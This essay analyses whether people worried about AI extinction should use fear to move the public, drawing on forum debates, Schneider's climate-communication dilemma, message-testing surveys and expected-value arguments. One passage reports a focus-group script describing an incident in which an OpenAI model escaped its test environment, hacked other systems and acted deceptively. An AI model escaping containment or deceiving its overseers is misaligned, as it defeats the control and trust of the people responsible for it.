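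Valentine thought that people who think only about avoiding doom may steer towards it. He gave the example of a toddler who wants to chew a toxic marker pen. Taking the pen away only upsets the child, so a sensible adult offers something else, such as a colourful whisk. He thought attention generally works the same way. When he joined the rationalists in 2011, they hoped to become much saner and more capable, and then help the rest of the world do the same. That hope faded and, as far as he could tell, no other shared hope replaced it. He now heard people ask whether it was ethical to have children, or say there was no point in saving for retirement.

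The adult in this example already has a whisk. One commenter agreed that a positive vision was needed and asked what it was, but Valentine had only suggested that people start discussing it by 2028. Not every danger calls for a positive vision. A town that has to evacuate by Thursday doesn't first need to agree on what sort of town to build next. People who want governments to halt superintelligence could say that they are defending the world they already have. A shared aim matters more if the campaign will last for decades, because people will need a reason to stay in it.

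### Childhood trauma as an explanation

Valentine's most speculative claim is about where the fear comes from. His father used to say that people who can't face their own deaths project the fear onto the world, and so see plausible problems as the end of everything. Valentine suspected an earlier cause in the AI-risk community. He supposed that many very clever people had suffered some trauma before they could speak, such as a mother who wouldn't hold them.

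He imagined that such a person has something like a hurt infant inside, which can cry only by making the whole world look horrifying. When other people agree that the world is horrifying, it feels a little like being heard. But nobody has comforted the infant, so it cries louder, and a group of such people talk each other into believing things are worse and worse. Valentine had made a similar case in a 2022 post, "Here's the exit", which some commenters had found much more annoying.

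Valentine connected the idea with an experience he had at a retreat in about 2015. He was telling a facilitator that humanity was ignoring its real problems. The facilitator said he didn't follow all of it but that Valentine seemed upset, and offered him a hug. Valentine started crying. He came away with no new ideas about AI, but he felt better.

One commenter accused Valentine of something close to Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for assuming that people are wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong. Another wrote that the danger of building a superintelligence doesn't depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton and other worried researchers "were held as a baby". Valentine answered that he wasn't trying to refute the case for AI risk. He thought the danger could be real while trauma made people exaggerate it, and that more good arguments for doom would not show whether they were exaggerating.

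That is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Another commenter pointed out that terror and doom can easily coexist. People's terror is a reason to trust some of their arguments less, which leaves everyone more uncertain but doesn't make doom unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of doom within ten years at 5–20% would still have good reason to work on preventing it.

The trauma claim is also very hard to test, because someone who denies being afraid might be hiding the fear from themselves. Valentine acknowledged this and said that anyone quite sure of their view of AI could reasonably ignore the claim. Commenters suggested two ways to check it, one of which was to use questionnaires and heart-rate monitors to find out whether people feel worse once they become convinced of AI risk. Valentine liked this suggestion but said he was poorly suited to carrying it out.

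The other was to look at which topics people spend time on. The commenter who suggested this thought that forecasting when AI will arrive is far more gripping than useful, while interpretability research, which tries to work out what is going on inside AI models, is far more useful than gripping. People driven by emotion should therefore spend too much time on timelines, and the commenter's overall impression was that most people involved in AI safety do. But people would first have to agree on how useful timelines are, and even a clear result couldn't distinguish infant trauma from an ordinary fascination with dates.

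Some of the people Valentine was describing said they didn't fit. One thought AI doom before 2030 was pretty plausible but wasn't scared by default, and tended to relax until OpenAI did something attention-grabbing. Another considered themselves more traumatised than most people on the forum, yet had much longer timelines. Valentine replied that most kinds of trauma don't turn people into AI doomers, just as most kinds don't turn people into alcoholics. That may be true, but if only an unspecified kind of trauma counts, it's hard to see who could be a counterexample.

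He told several commenters that trauma was only an example, and that he cared more about the general pattern, in which people seem drawn to predictions of doom whether or not they're true. Others offered different explanations. People might enjoy belonging to a group that knows a terrible secret, or bond over a shared worry because they have no shared hope. One commenter suggested that the end of the world gives people a good excuse to ignore overdue bills and dirty dishes.

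This weaker claim is easier to believe, and anyone can investigate it without knowing about people's childhoods, for instance by checking whether their forecasts keep being wrong in the same direction. Valentine's practical objections to a long campaign of fear don't need the trauma theory either, because years of fear could exhaust people just as badly if the fear came from an accurate forecast.

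## Other answers: plain candour, nearer harms, and rejecting the premise

People who want to frighten the public and people who want to calm it both choose their words partly for their emotional effect. Nate Soares thinks people who expect AI doom should do this much less and say what they believe. Some campaigners who share his worry would rather talk about jobs and children, which the public already cares about. Other critics think the fear of doom is unfounded, or that talking about doom helps AI companies avoid questions about the harm they are doing now.

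### Saying what one believes

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. In 2025, a few months before their book came out, he published MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He complained that many people who understand the danger hide it behind milder worries, especially in Washington. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that a superintelligence wiping everyone out was the greater worry, and that this could start in as little as three years.

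Soares thinks people treat a belief as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it. He also thinks a timid proposal makes a grave warning harder to believe. His example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to say openly that the bill was about extinction. The legislature weakened it, and the governor vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too mild. Politicians such as Ted Cruz were talking about AI as if it were an ordinary young industry that regulation would handicap in the race with China. Soares didn't blame them, because he thought nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admitted that the episode fitted his friend's view as well as his own.

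He had somewhat better evidence from asking people to endorse the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. So blunt talk of extinction doesn't necessarily put serious people off, but they may still not act on it.

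Soares uses "courage" to describe what a speaker says, not a rude or overconfident tone, and he thinks a speaker can tell a senator they're free to disagree. But what he wants people to say can be alarming, such as "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." Anyone who believed that sentence would probably be frightened, so a listener might not be able to tell Soares's candour from a fear appeal.

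A campaigner who uses fear as a tool and a candid speaker would stop giving the same warning for different reasons. If the campaigner learned that frightened people do nothing, they should drop the warning, however true it is. If they instead became privately more hopeful about AI, they would still have a reason to keep using it as long as it worked. A candid speaker would keep giving the warning even if frightened people did nothing, but would stop if they became more hopeful. So research on whether fear appeals work can't by itself refute Soares, although he does say that candour works.

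In practice the line is hard to draw, because nobody can say everything they believe. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 25% also thinks things will probably turn out better than that, and can honestly begin with either point. They also have to choose how vividly to describe the danger. The darker ending of *AI 2027* has AI killing nearly everyone with a bioweapon, and one reader of the essay complained that its writers often refer to this elsewhere as AI "taking over". That description fits the story, but it is much less frightening and could leave a listener thinking that everybody survives.

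Speakers also choose when to speak. Soares told Yudkowsky that it was a good time for a book after he noticed the message working in private meetings with officials, and he asked readers to order it early so that it would reach the best-seller lists. Neither was dishonest. But a campaigner can mislead the public without saying anything false, and will do so by speaking up after every alarming incident and keeping quiet after every reassuring one.

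It is also unclear what candour requires of people who are unsure. Soares thinks they get lost in arguments about whether the risk is 25% or 90%, and so forget to tell officials that the whole race to build superintelligence is reckless. One commenter replied that someone at 25% can't honestly just say "this should stop", because many ways of stopping might make the world much worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who confidently said that the Shah's regime had to end, and were right in a sense, but didn't get the ending they wanted. To be candid, someone at 25% has to include their doubt about what to do, even if that makes the message less stirring.

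### Schneider's double bind

Climate scientists had this argument decades earlier. In the summer of 1988, heat, drought and fires in the United States put global warming on magazine covers and the evening news. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who had long warned about warming, was pleased by the attention but uneasy. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, Schneider (1988) explained that one hot summer can't show that the climate has changed. He feared that scientists would lose the public's interest and some of their credibility if the next summer was cold and wet.

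He said scientists were in a "double ethical bind". Loyalty to the scientific method obliged them to include every caveat. As people who wanted to prevent harm, they also had to reach the public, and a twenty-second television spot that might reach 50 million Americans had no room for caveats. He had no formula for balancing these duties, but he warned scientists who stayed out of public discussion that others would speak for their science.

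In 1989 he told *Discover* magazine, more bluntly, that scientists had to "offer up scary scenarios", simplify, and make little mention of their doubts to capture the public's imagination. He said each of them had to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both."

Critics quoted the remark for years, usually without its last sentence. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, the American Physical Society's newspaper, and falsely quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth". Schneider replied there that he had been deploring a style of journalism that forces this choice on people, and that he had long campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means.

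He also said he handled the bind by looking for metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and by writing at every length from editorials to books, so that anyone who heard the short version could look up the caveats. He wanted scientists to say which of their probabilities were objective and which subjective, and to tell audiences that deciding what to do is a value judgement, unlike estimating what can happen and how likely it is.

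His favourite metaphor was a set of dice with, say, 120 faces, each standing for some kind of weather. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. A single hot summer might be an ordinary roll or a sign that someone has loaded the dice, and the gases keep building up during the time it takes to find out.

Schneider's defence is mostly convincing, because the 1988 editorial made the same points at length and nobody could mistake it for advice to lie. But he accepted that a scientist on television would leave out doubts that a colleague would want to hear, and Soares would presumably accept this too. The dice metaphor is harder to apply to AI, because Schneider based his dice on a long record of past weather and there is no such record for superintelligences. Anyone who gives the public a probability of AI doom is giving a subjective one and, by Schneider's standard, should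 say so.

Scientists can also leave things out to keep people calm. *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, describes a "reverse double ethical bind". Some researchers had come to believe that fear doesn't get people working on slow, chronic problems, and that people need hope of a better world. According to one argument discussed in the post, they therefore played down the worst cases. If so, they were managing the audience's feelings just as much as someone who exaggerates, so a person can oppose fear appeals and still not be candid.

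### Jobs and children

Another group of campaigners thinks extinction is the wrong subject for a public campaign. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI might cause human extinction and want governments to act on that risk. But they argue that politicians won't stand up to the technology lobby unless voters care a great deal about AI, and that years of warnings about extinction haven't made voters care.

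They blame three psychological barriers. First, people avoid reminders of their own deaths. According to terror management theory, such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, so a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may catch their attention and then lead them to dismiss the message. Second, people underestimate exponential growth, which makes the pace of a story like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. Third, people engage more readily with things they can connect to their own lives (the self-reference effect), and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

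Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they inferred all this from research on other subjects, and that no experiment has shown that these barriers affect how people respond to warnings about AI. The first barrier also fits their own evidence badly, because the AI stories that they say gripped the public most were about death. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too. Parents who read about him were reminded of mortality. The self-reference effect explains their interest better, since any parent can imagine losing a child.

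They had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. About 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But they report that around 60% of people in various polls say they worry about losing control of AI, a figure that has held steady. So about as many people seem to worry about loss of control as about jobs, though they don't rank AI high among their country's problems and tend to think a catastrophe unlikely.

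To find out which messages might move people, they tested 18 on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the person picked the most and the least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling and like it because people can't rate everything highly.

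Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and all three messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction got a modest response, strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People picked messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive more often than as most persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average score of all. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health score. Without it, that theme would have averaged about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often.

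The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The method also measures only relative appeal. Someone who found all 18 messages alarming would still have had to mark some as least compelling, so a theme can come last without putting anybody off. The three short messages about existential risk are also a small sample of the ways to describe the danger.

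A larger problem is that Trippenbach and colleagues asked respondents which message would make them more likely to act, but didn't check whether any of them did so, such as by signing a petition. Their focus groups also give reason to doubt the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a threat to them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win the test but lead people to retrain instead of taking political action.

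Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates. They come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they wrote the paper to work out how to mobilise the public. That doesn't make the ranking wrong, since they want action on extinction and had no obvious reason to hope it would rank last. But their advocacy does call for more caution about their next claim, that a movement about jobs and children would end up reducing the risk of extinction.

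They call this step spillover. Outrage over chatbots and suicide might lead to laws that require safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy security merged into a single cause, the environment. They admit that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots, which would satisfy the public and leave regulators no better able to deal with a superintelligence.

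### Starting with jobs and getting to extinction

A campaign can address both present problems and possible catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they heard a script. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It went on to the possibility of AI causing a catastrophe or threatening humanity by itself, and ended with proposals for regulation.

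In the first round, in late July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support the part about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The part about catastrophe had seemed like fearmongering in July, but now it seemed plausible to them.

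This counts against a suggestion by Trippenbach and colleagues that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. Perhaps people mainly lacked an example. But these were focus groups, not a randomised experiment, and Engagious changed other things between the rounds. For instance, the new script included an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, which may have made it easier to accept. Participants in the first round also supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a campaign for those rules might not need to mention extinction.

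Whether a campaigner can candidly leave extinction out depends on what they hide. A true leaflet on chatbots and children is not deceptive, and many people who fear extinction also care about children. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a newcomer to AI safety, recommends at most raising extinction later, and its writer objects to few of the usual arguments about catastrophe. By the end of the script that Engagious tested, the listener also knows that the speaker is worried about extinction and can decide what to make of that.

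The case is different if campaigners never mention their real reason. Suppose parents join a campaign over chatbots and win an age limit. They may reasonably think they have succeeded and stop campaigning, while Trippenbach and colleagues would think the campaign had stalled. The parents would have supported a plan without being told its further goal, which some of them might have thought absurd.

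Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. They published their reasoning openly, so the plan is not secret, but a parent handed a leaflet is unlikely to have read the paper. Pointing readers to a fuller account, as Schneider does with audiences, would help, provided the leaflet itself says that the organisers also fear extinction.

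Soares objects to the whole approach in MIRI's essay and the discussion below it. He argues that talking about a concern other than the one that motivates you wastes the opportunity, confuses people trying to understand the situation and makes them suspicious. It can also alienate allies who agree about extinction but dislike the milder proposals. He has little evidence that this happens often, and the dial tests suggest that nearer harms can introduce people to the subject. His objection is strongest when the campaigner wants a halt to superintelligence. Safety tests and audits might eventually lead to a halt, but a public that has heard only about jobs and chatbots would have no reason to demand one.

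### Rejecting the premise

All of these people think AI doom is a serious possibility. If it isn't, there is no reason to frighten anyone about it, and being candid means saying the danger is imaginary.

The science writer Philip Ball comes close to this in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), a response to a panic that began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god."

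Ball thinks she should have asked where the number came from. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best what it will do, and that the industry has encouraged this for years by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work is beyond everyone else. He adds that the industry also draws on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines. He thinks the real counter-argument is about this framing rather than the numbers or probabilities.

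Ball is right that someone can be an expert at training models but not at forecasting the fate of humanity, and that an interviewer who accepts a figure without asking for the reasoning doesn't help viewers. But explaining where a belief came from doesn't refute it, as Valentine's critics also pointed out. Someone deciding whether to be frightened needs to know roughly how likely doom is, and if 10% is far too high, the best reply would explain why. Hinton is also an awkward example for Ball, because he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger.

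Natasha Lennard, a columnist at *The Intercept*, wrote *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) just after Altman, Amodei and Musk had joined calls for a slowdown in AI development. She argues that, whatever such people believe, talk of existential risk is a very convenient way for them to avoid dealing with the known harms of their products. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and New York was banning AI from classrooms.

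*Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The editorial called stories about existential risk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. This wording combines two claims, that the distant danger isn't real and that talking about it crowds out other problems. Evidence about what people pay attention to can test only the second claim.

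### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The February 2024 experiment had 3,000 Americans, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

They showed one group of participants five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group saw five about immediate harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.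 If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate immediate harms as less serious than the control group did.

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, a few will look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values in the table to allow for this.

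| Rating of immediate harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the drop of 0.42 in perceived impact looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It didn't reappear in the larger third study, where people rated every outcome instead of one picked at random. The clearest result in the table suggests the opposite, since people in the first study who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be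 'either-or'".

The experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. People can also give high ratings to any number of dangers, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reviews the research and counts the experiments against the idea that individuals get distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

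Lennard's complaint is mainly of this second kind, because she is writing about what powerful people get to avoid. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported even here. The argument works only if talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on future dangers and that focus leaves less attention for present ones. But attention isn't always fixed. The paper cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that people weren't ignoring current harms in policy or public debate, and that interest in those harms had sometimes grown alongside interest in extinction.

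That analysis predates the events of 2026, so it can't show what effect the executives' warnings had. Lennard's examples suggest that the public, at least, wasn't distracted beforehand, since opposition to data centres and classroom AI grew during years of talk about doom. To show that the warnings helped the companies, she would need to find a legislature that dropped a bill on present harms to discuss extinction, or a regulator that moved staff from present harms to extinction risk.

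Even if someone found such a case, its importance would depend on how real the danger is. A person who thinks AI may well kill everyone within a few years could accept that warnings take some attention away from data centres and still think the warnings were justified. Ball would object to the warnings even if they distracted nobody.

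## How assuming imminent doom changes the answer

Hardly anyone objects to frightening people who are about to die and could still escape. It is harder to know what to do when nobody can tell whether the danger is close. The commenter who answered Valentine near the end of *Consider chilling out in 2028* thought that even a small chance of imminent doom was enough. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

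1. If doom is imminent, scaring people into action is the right response.
2. Scaring people is bad, but extinction is far worse.
3. Nobody can yet be extremely confident that doom is not imminent.
4. So people who worry about AI should keep scaring others until someone can be that confident.

The commenter was unsure of the first premise, and without it the argument is no reason to frighten anyone. It can only help people who already believe in frightening the public decide how long to continue. Valentine attacked the premise, so the two never examined the rest of the argument.

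### The 99th-percentile rule

The commenter wanted to stop at the 99th percentile of the community's forecasts. One way to get that figure is to suppose that staying calm when doom is near is 99 times as bad as scaring people when it isn't. If the chance that doom is near is 1%, staying calm carries a 1% risk of losing 99 units and scaring people carries a 99% risk of losing one unit, so the expected losses are equal. If the chance is higher, scaring people is better, and if it is lower, it's time to stop.

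By this rule, an uneventful 2028 would change little. Another commenter compared Valentine's proposal to asking when Covid would hit, getting a median date, and telling people to relax once that date passed, even though things were still getting worse.

Someone objected that such reasoning leads to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens an astronomically large harm if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can always name a harm big enough to make paying look sensible. The objector said that people shouldn't act on extremely unlikely events just because the stakes are huge, and that by the same logic they would have to worry about the welfare of electrons.

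The commenter replied that this only changes which percentile of the forecast to use. They had already tried to allow for the objection, since they thought extinction was much more than 99 times worse than scaring people. Someone who wouldn't act on a 1% chance of doom would probably act on a 50% chance, but the median forecast was still well past 2028.

This is a fair answer to the objection, because 1% isn't a tiny probability. People insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. But the choice of percentile matters a lot, because someone who stops at the median and someone who stops at the 99th percentile could easily disagree for a decade or more about whether to keep frightening the public.

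The date when the chance of doom falls to 1% also depends on how likely someone thought doom was at the start, so it may not be the 99th-percentile date. If they started out thinking there was a 50% chance that doom would come on roughly the forecasters' schedule, and a 50% chance that it would never come, then the chance that it is still coming is about 1% once the 99th-percentile date passes without disaster. If they started at 90%, the chance at that date is still about 8%. If they started at 10%, it would have fallen to 1% by the 91st percentile, and they could have stopped earlier.

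Quiet years may also be weaker evidence than this arithmetic assumes. One commenter called 2028 a terrible year for changing one's mind, because they expected much the same events until then whether AI led to doom or fizzled out. Another pointed out that slow progress is evidence about when superintelligence will come, but very little evidence about how dangerous it will be. The obvious test would be to build a superintelligence, which they compared to pulling the trigger to find out whether a gun is loaded.

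In practice, forecasters also revise their forecasts, and if the 99th percentile date moves back every year, it will never arrive. The commenter hoped that other events might allow a quicker verdict. Otherwise, for the rule to work, people would have to take the date from forecasts already on record and keep it fixed.

Most importantly, the rule leaves out the chance that scaring people won't prevent extinction. In the calculation above, scaring people avoids the whole loss of 99 units. If it instead lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points, it gains about two units if doom is near and still loses one if it isn't. The chance of imminent doom then has to be about 34%, not 1%, before scaring people is worthwhile. The commenter could reply that extinction is 10,000 times worse than scaring people, which brings the threshold back down to about 0.5%. As long as the only harm from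 scaring people is their fear, a high enough estimate of how bad extinction is will always justify it.

### When alarm adds to a later danger

That reply fails if scaring people can make extinction more likely. Valentine's reasons for doubting the first premise suggest how it might. Suppose campaigners frighten the public this year and doom turns out not to be near. Some people will have gone numb, and others will have stopped trusting those who warned them. If a deadly danger arrives in fifteen years, perhaps from AI, fewer people may respond.

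Four quantities are enough to compare the two risks. Let *p* be the chance that doom is imminent, and *b* the amount by which alarm cuts the risk of extinction if it is. Let *q* be the chance that a deadly danger comes along later if doom is not imminent, and *d* the amount by which numbness and lost trust make that later danger more lethal. Alarm lowers the total risk of extinction only when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *q* × *d*

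The left side is the risk that alarm removes now, and the right side is the risk that it adds later. Accounting for how bad extinction is would multiply both sides by the same number, so it wouldn't change which side is larger. Someone who thinks extinction is 99 times worse than scaring people should therefore reach the same decision as someone who thinks it is a million times worse. The second premise, that extinction is far worse than fear, no longer helps the case for alarm.

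Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that alarm would cut the risk from imminent doom by two percentage points, that there is a 30% chance of a deadly danger later, and that a false alarm would make that later danger one point more lethal. Alarm then removes two points of risk if doom is certainly imminent, and adds 0.3 points (30% of one point) if it certainly isn't. The benefit and harm are equal when *p*, the probability that doom is imminent, is about 13%. At 50%, alarm removes one point of risk and adds 0.15. At 5%, it removes 0.1 points but adds nearly 0.3, so frightening people would make extinction more likely overall.

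The break-even chance moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | *b* | *q* | *d* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 points | 30% | 1 point | 13% |
| Alarm is half as effective | 1 point | 30% | 1 point | 23% |
| Alarm does half as much lasting damage | 2 points | 30% | 0.5 points | 7% |
| A later danger is twice as likely | 2 points | 60% | 1 point | 23% |

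It could move much further, because either *b* or *d* might be zero or negative. If a false alarm left behind good laws and a better-informed public, *d* would be negative, and any chance of imminent doom would justify alarm that works. The commenter's conclusion would then be too cautious, if anything. If frightened people do nothing useful, *b* is zero, and alarm is pointless even when doom is certain. Experiments on fear appeals are evidence about *b*, and the history of false alarms is evidence about *d*.

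The inequality also treats alarm as a single decision, whereas Valentine was worried about a norm. A community that raised the alarm whenever the chance of doom reached 13% would be wrong between six and seven times for every time it was right. If each false alarm reduced trust further, the fifth would do more damage than the first, and the threshold ought to rise each time. This is a better reason for Valentine's very high bar than anything about a single warning. The people deciding whether to raise the alarm are also usually frightened already, and if fear pushes up their estimate of *p*, they will cross any threshold too soon.

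### Fear that fades and laws that stay

So far *b* has been a fixed number, but it depends on how much time passes between the warning and the danger. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the effect of a scare on what people do halves every six months. A quarter of the effect remains after a year, and 1/64 after three years.

In the starting example, alarm was worth two points. If the decisive moment comes a year after the scare, alarm is worth half a point, and the break-even chance of doom rises from 13% to about 38%. If the moment comes three years after, alarm is worth about 0.03 points, and the break-even chance is about 91%. Someone who believes that fear fades this fast has good reason to want both high confidence and a short wait, as Valentine did in his concession about the next year, even if they think deaths three years away matter just as much.

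Campaigners can scare people again, though people may respond less each time. Trust might also recover, which would shrink the right side of the inequality. More importantly, some effects of fear outlast the fear. If frightened voters get a law passed within six months, it still binds AI companies three years later, when most of those voters have stopped worrying about AI. A treaty or an inspectorate would also last. A campaigner who expects doom in three years should therefore care less about how frightened people are than about whether they get such measures adopted while they are frightened.

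Laws also take time. If a government needs eighteen months to pass one, an alarm raised a year before doom comes too late, however frightened everybody is. Valentine's one-year condition saves the alarm for when fear would be freshest, but that leaves time only for quick measures. A company can stop training a model on the day its directors decide to, but an international agreement would be very hard to reach within a year.

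### Which future to plan for

The inequality averages over the near and the distant future, but people don't have to plan for the average. The commenter who thought Valentine's date made no sense under about 80% of forecasts saw a good reason for short timelines to get so much publicity. A reasonable government will have time to notice the danger and respond if doom is a long way off, but somebody has to change the government's mind now if it is close. On this view, a campaigner can sensibly talk mostly about the near future while thinking that doom is more likely to come later.

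But that commenter wasn't sure the advice was right. They were pessimistic about humanity behaving reasonably, and thought the situation was very hard if AI was less than five years away, but that five to fifteen years left lots of hope. They said people "might just want to grieve" over the shortest timelines. They didn't feel comfortable telling anyone not to raise the alarm, but they expected the alarm to cause problems later, because many listeners would come away believing that the community had confidently predicted doom within a few years.

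Imminent doom is the more urgent case, but it may also be where effort does the least good, and then *b* is small exactly when *p* is large. Another commenter doubted that strategy had much to do with the publicity. They thought forecasts of imminent doom spread better than others, and that people should discount for this before deciding how much extra attention the near future deserves.

The thread also disagreed about when to work hardest. The commenter who wanted people to rest first and sprint later made two exceptions. Some people should always be sprinting as a hedge, though fewer than were doing so then, and anybody who really believed the end was less than two years away should ignore the advice. By November 2026 the second exception applied to some of the best-known forecasters in the field. Under the same advice, most readers should have relaxed in 2025 and some of them should perhaps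 sprint now, but people can only follow it if they recognise the last two years when they begin.

Someone else argued for acting early regardless of when doom might come. They thought work done in 2025 would have more influence than later work, because the world was just starting to notice AI and the existing powers would control the story more the longer people waited. They had been planning a companion to Valentine's post, advising people to act as if timelines were short for about a year and then reconsider. They also reported that they had tried working harder, accepting that they would burn out afterwards, but had burned out immediately.

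This argument is about public opinion and the argument for pacing is about stamina, so both can be right. A campaign can speak up while opinion is forming and still let its staff rest. The conflict is sharper for the public, because people can't take turns being frightened as staff can take turns working, and a campaign that gets everyone's attention in 2025 may not be able to get it back in 2028.

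Even a correct forecast can lead a community to fund the wrong mix of projects. One commenter quoted a passage from an earlier essay about a hypothetical case in which everyone agrees, correctly, that AGI is coming within ten years. Each funder pays for the few most important projects on the same list and stops. Projects that would take thirty years to produce results get nothing, although a sensible community would want a few of them in case AGI comes late. The mistake is that each funder acts on the forecast without checking what the others have already funded. Alarm probably makes this worse, since a frightened donor is unlikely to want to hear about work that is decades from being useful.

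Mowshowitz proposes a test for plans that doesn't require choosing one future. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes there will be more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't. Few fear campaigns would pass the second part. Campaigners who tell people they have one year left need to plan what to say if that year passes without disaster. Mowshowitz has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and he concludes that the world needs more time.

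In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky warned against the related habit of planning as if a convenient assumption were true because the situation looks hopeless without it. People seldom stop at one such assumption. A researcher might assume that AI will improve slowly, then that the companies will cooperate, and then that today's safety methods will keep working. If each of these has an independent 30% chance of being true, there is less than a 3% chance that all three are true, so the researcher is almost certainly planning for a world that doesn't exist.

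Yudkowsky was objecting to hopeful assumptions, but a grim one can be convenient too. Someone who plans only for doom next year doesn't have to think about pensions, the next election, or what people will say about the warning in 2030. Taking the commenter's first premise for granted has a similar effect, because it covers only what to do if doom is imminent, and alarm does most of its harm in later years if the doom doesn't come.

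One commenter compared AI to an asteroid that is certainly heading for Earth at an unknown speed, with the worst estimates putting it two or three years away. They thought people should spend less effort arguing over whose estimate was best and more on working out how not to get hit. That is sensible advice for engineers, whose job is the same whatever the date. It's less help to someone deciding whether to frighten the public, because that decision depends on the date, and because many people don't agree that the asteroid is coming.

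### How near doom looked in late 2026

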